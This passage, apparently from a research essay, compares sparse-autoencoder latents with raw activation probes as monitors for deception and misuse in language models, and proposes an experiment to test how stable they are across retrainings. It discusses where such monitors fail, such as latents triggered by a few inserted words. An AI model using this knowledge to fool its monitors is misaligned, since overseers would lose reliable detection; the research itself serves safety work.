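The 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both datasets, so the gain came from the choice of components and not just from using fewer. On a third dataset, the original probe already worked well, which left little room for improvement. The study covers only one model and one training set. But it weakens the case for SAEs, because principal components come from a standard calculation with no random seed, so the same data always give the same components, apart from their signs. A developer might get some of the benefit of readable features without the instability, although a component often mixes several concepts and may be harder to describe than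 a good latent.

None of these studies measured whether human reviewers do better with latents. A readable list may mainly make reviewers more confident. The word-insertion tests by Ma and colleagues showed that a latent with a plausible description can respond to a few words, and a reviewer who trusts the description would miss that.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared a monitor built on voted latents with a good probe on raw activations over several retrainings. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closest. It compares classifiers trained on latents from five dictionaries with different seeds to probes on the full activations, but the tasks are sentiment, emotion and news topics. It also chooses new latents and fits a new classifier for every dictionary, so it measures how well SAE classifiers work on average, not whether a particular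 monitor still works after retraining.

A more useful experiment would go like this:

1. Collect labelled conversations from one language model that cover several kinds of deception and misuse. Keep whole kinds out of training, and split the rest by template.
2. Build four monitors from the same labels: an SAE monitor with ordinary selection, an SAE monitor with voted latents, a linear raw probe, and a raw probe that pools over windows. Add a classifier that reads only the text.
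3. Train ten new dictionaries that played no part in the vote. Move both SAE monitors to each one by matching latents, first with the old weights and threshold and then after refitting.
4. Refit all the monitors on ten resamples of the labelled conversations, so that the raw probes also face some variation.
5. Test everything on the same held-out conversations. Report the share of each kind detected at a 1% false-alarm rate, and how much it varies between retrainings.
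6. Plant a misleading clue in the training data. Give one group of reviewers the latents and another group the raw probe's highest-scoring conversations, and record how many in each group find and fix the problem.

The text-only classifier matters because a monitor's output may depend on little more than the words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* recommends comparing the monitor with this classifier on prompts whose wording doesn't reveal the label.

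The experiment would need many deceptive conversations. If two monitors each detect about 80% of them and make independent errors, it would take about 500 conversations for each kind of deception to make a difference of five percentage points twice its standard error. Monitors that read the same conversations will often make the same errors, which lowers the number needed. Even so, the 424 deceptive runs that Zhang and colleagues collected would not be enough to cover several kinds.

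If voted latents keep working after the move in step 3 and ordinary ones don't, stability selection has solved the problem it was meant to solve. Whether that problem was worth solving depends on the results from the raw probes in step 5 and the reviewers in step 6.
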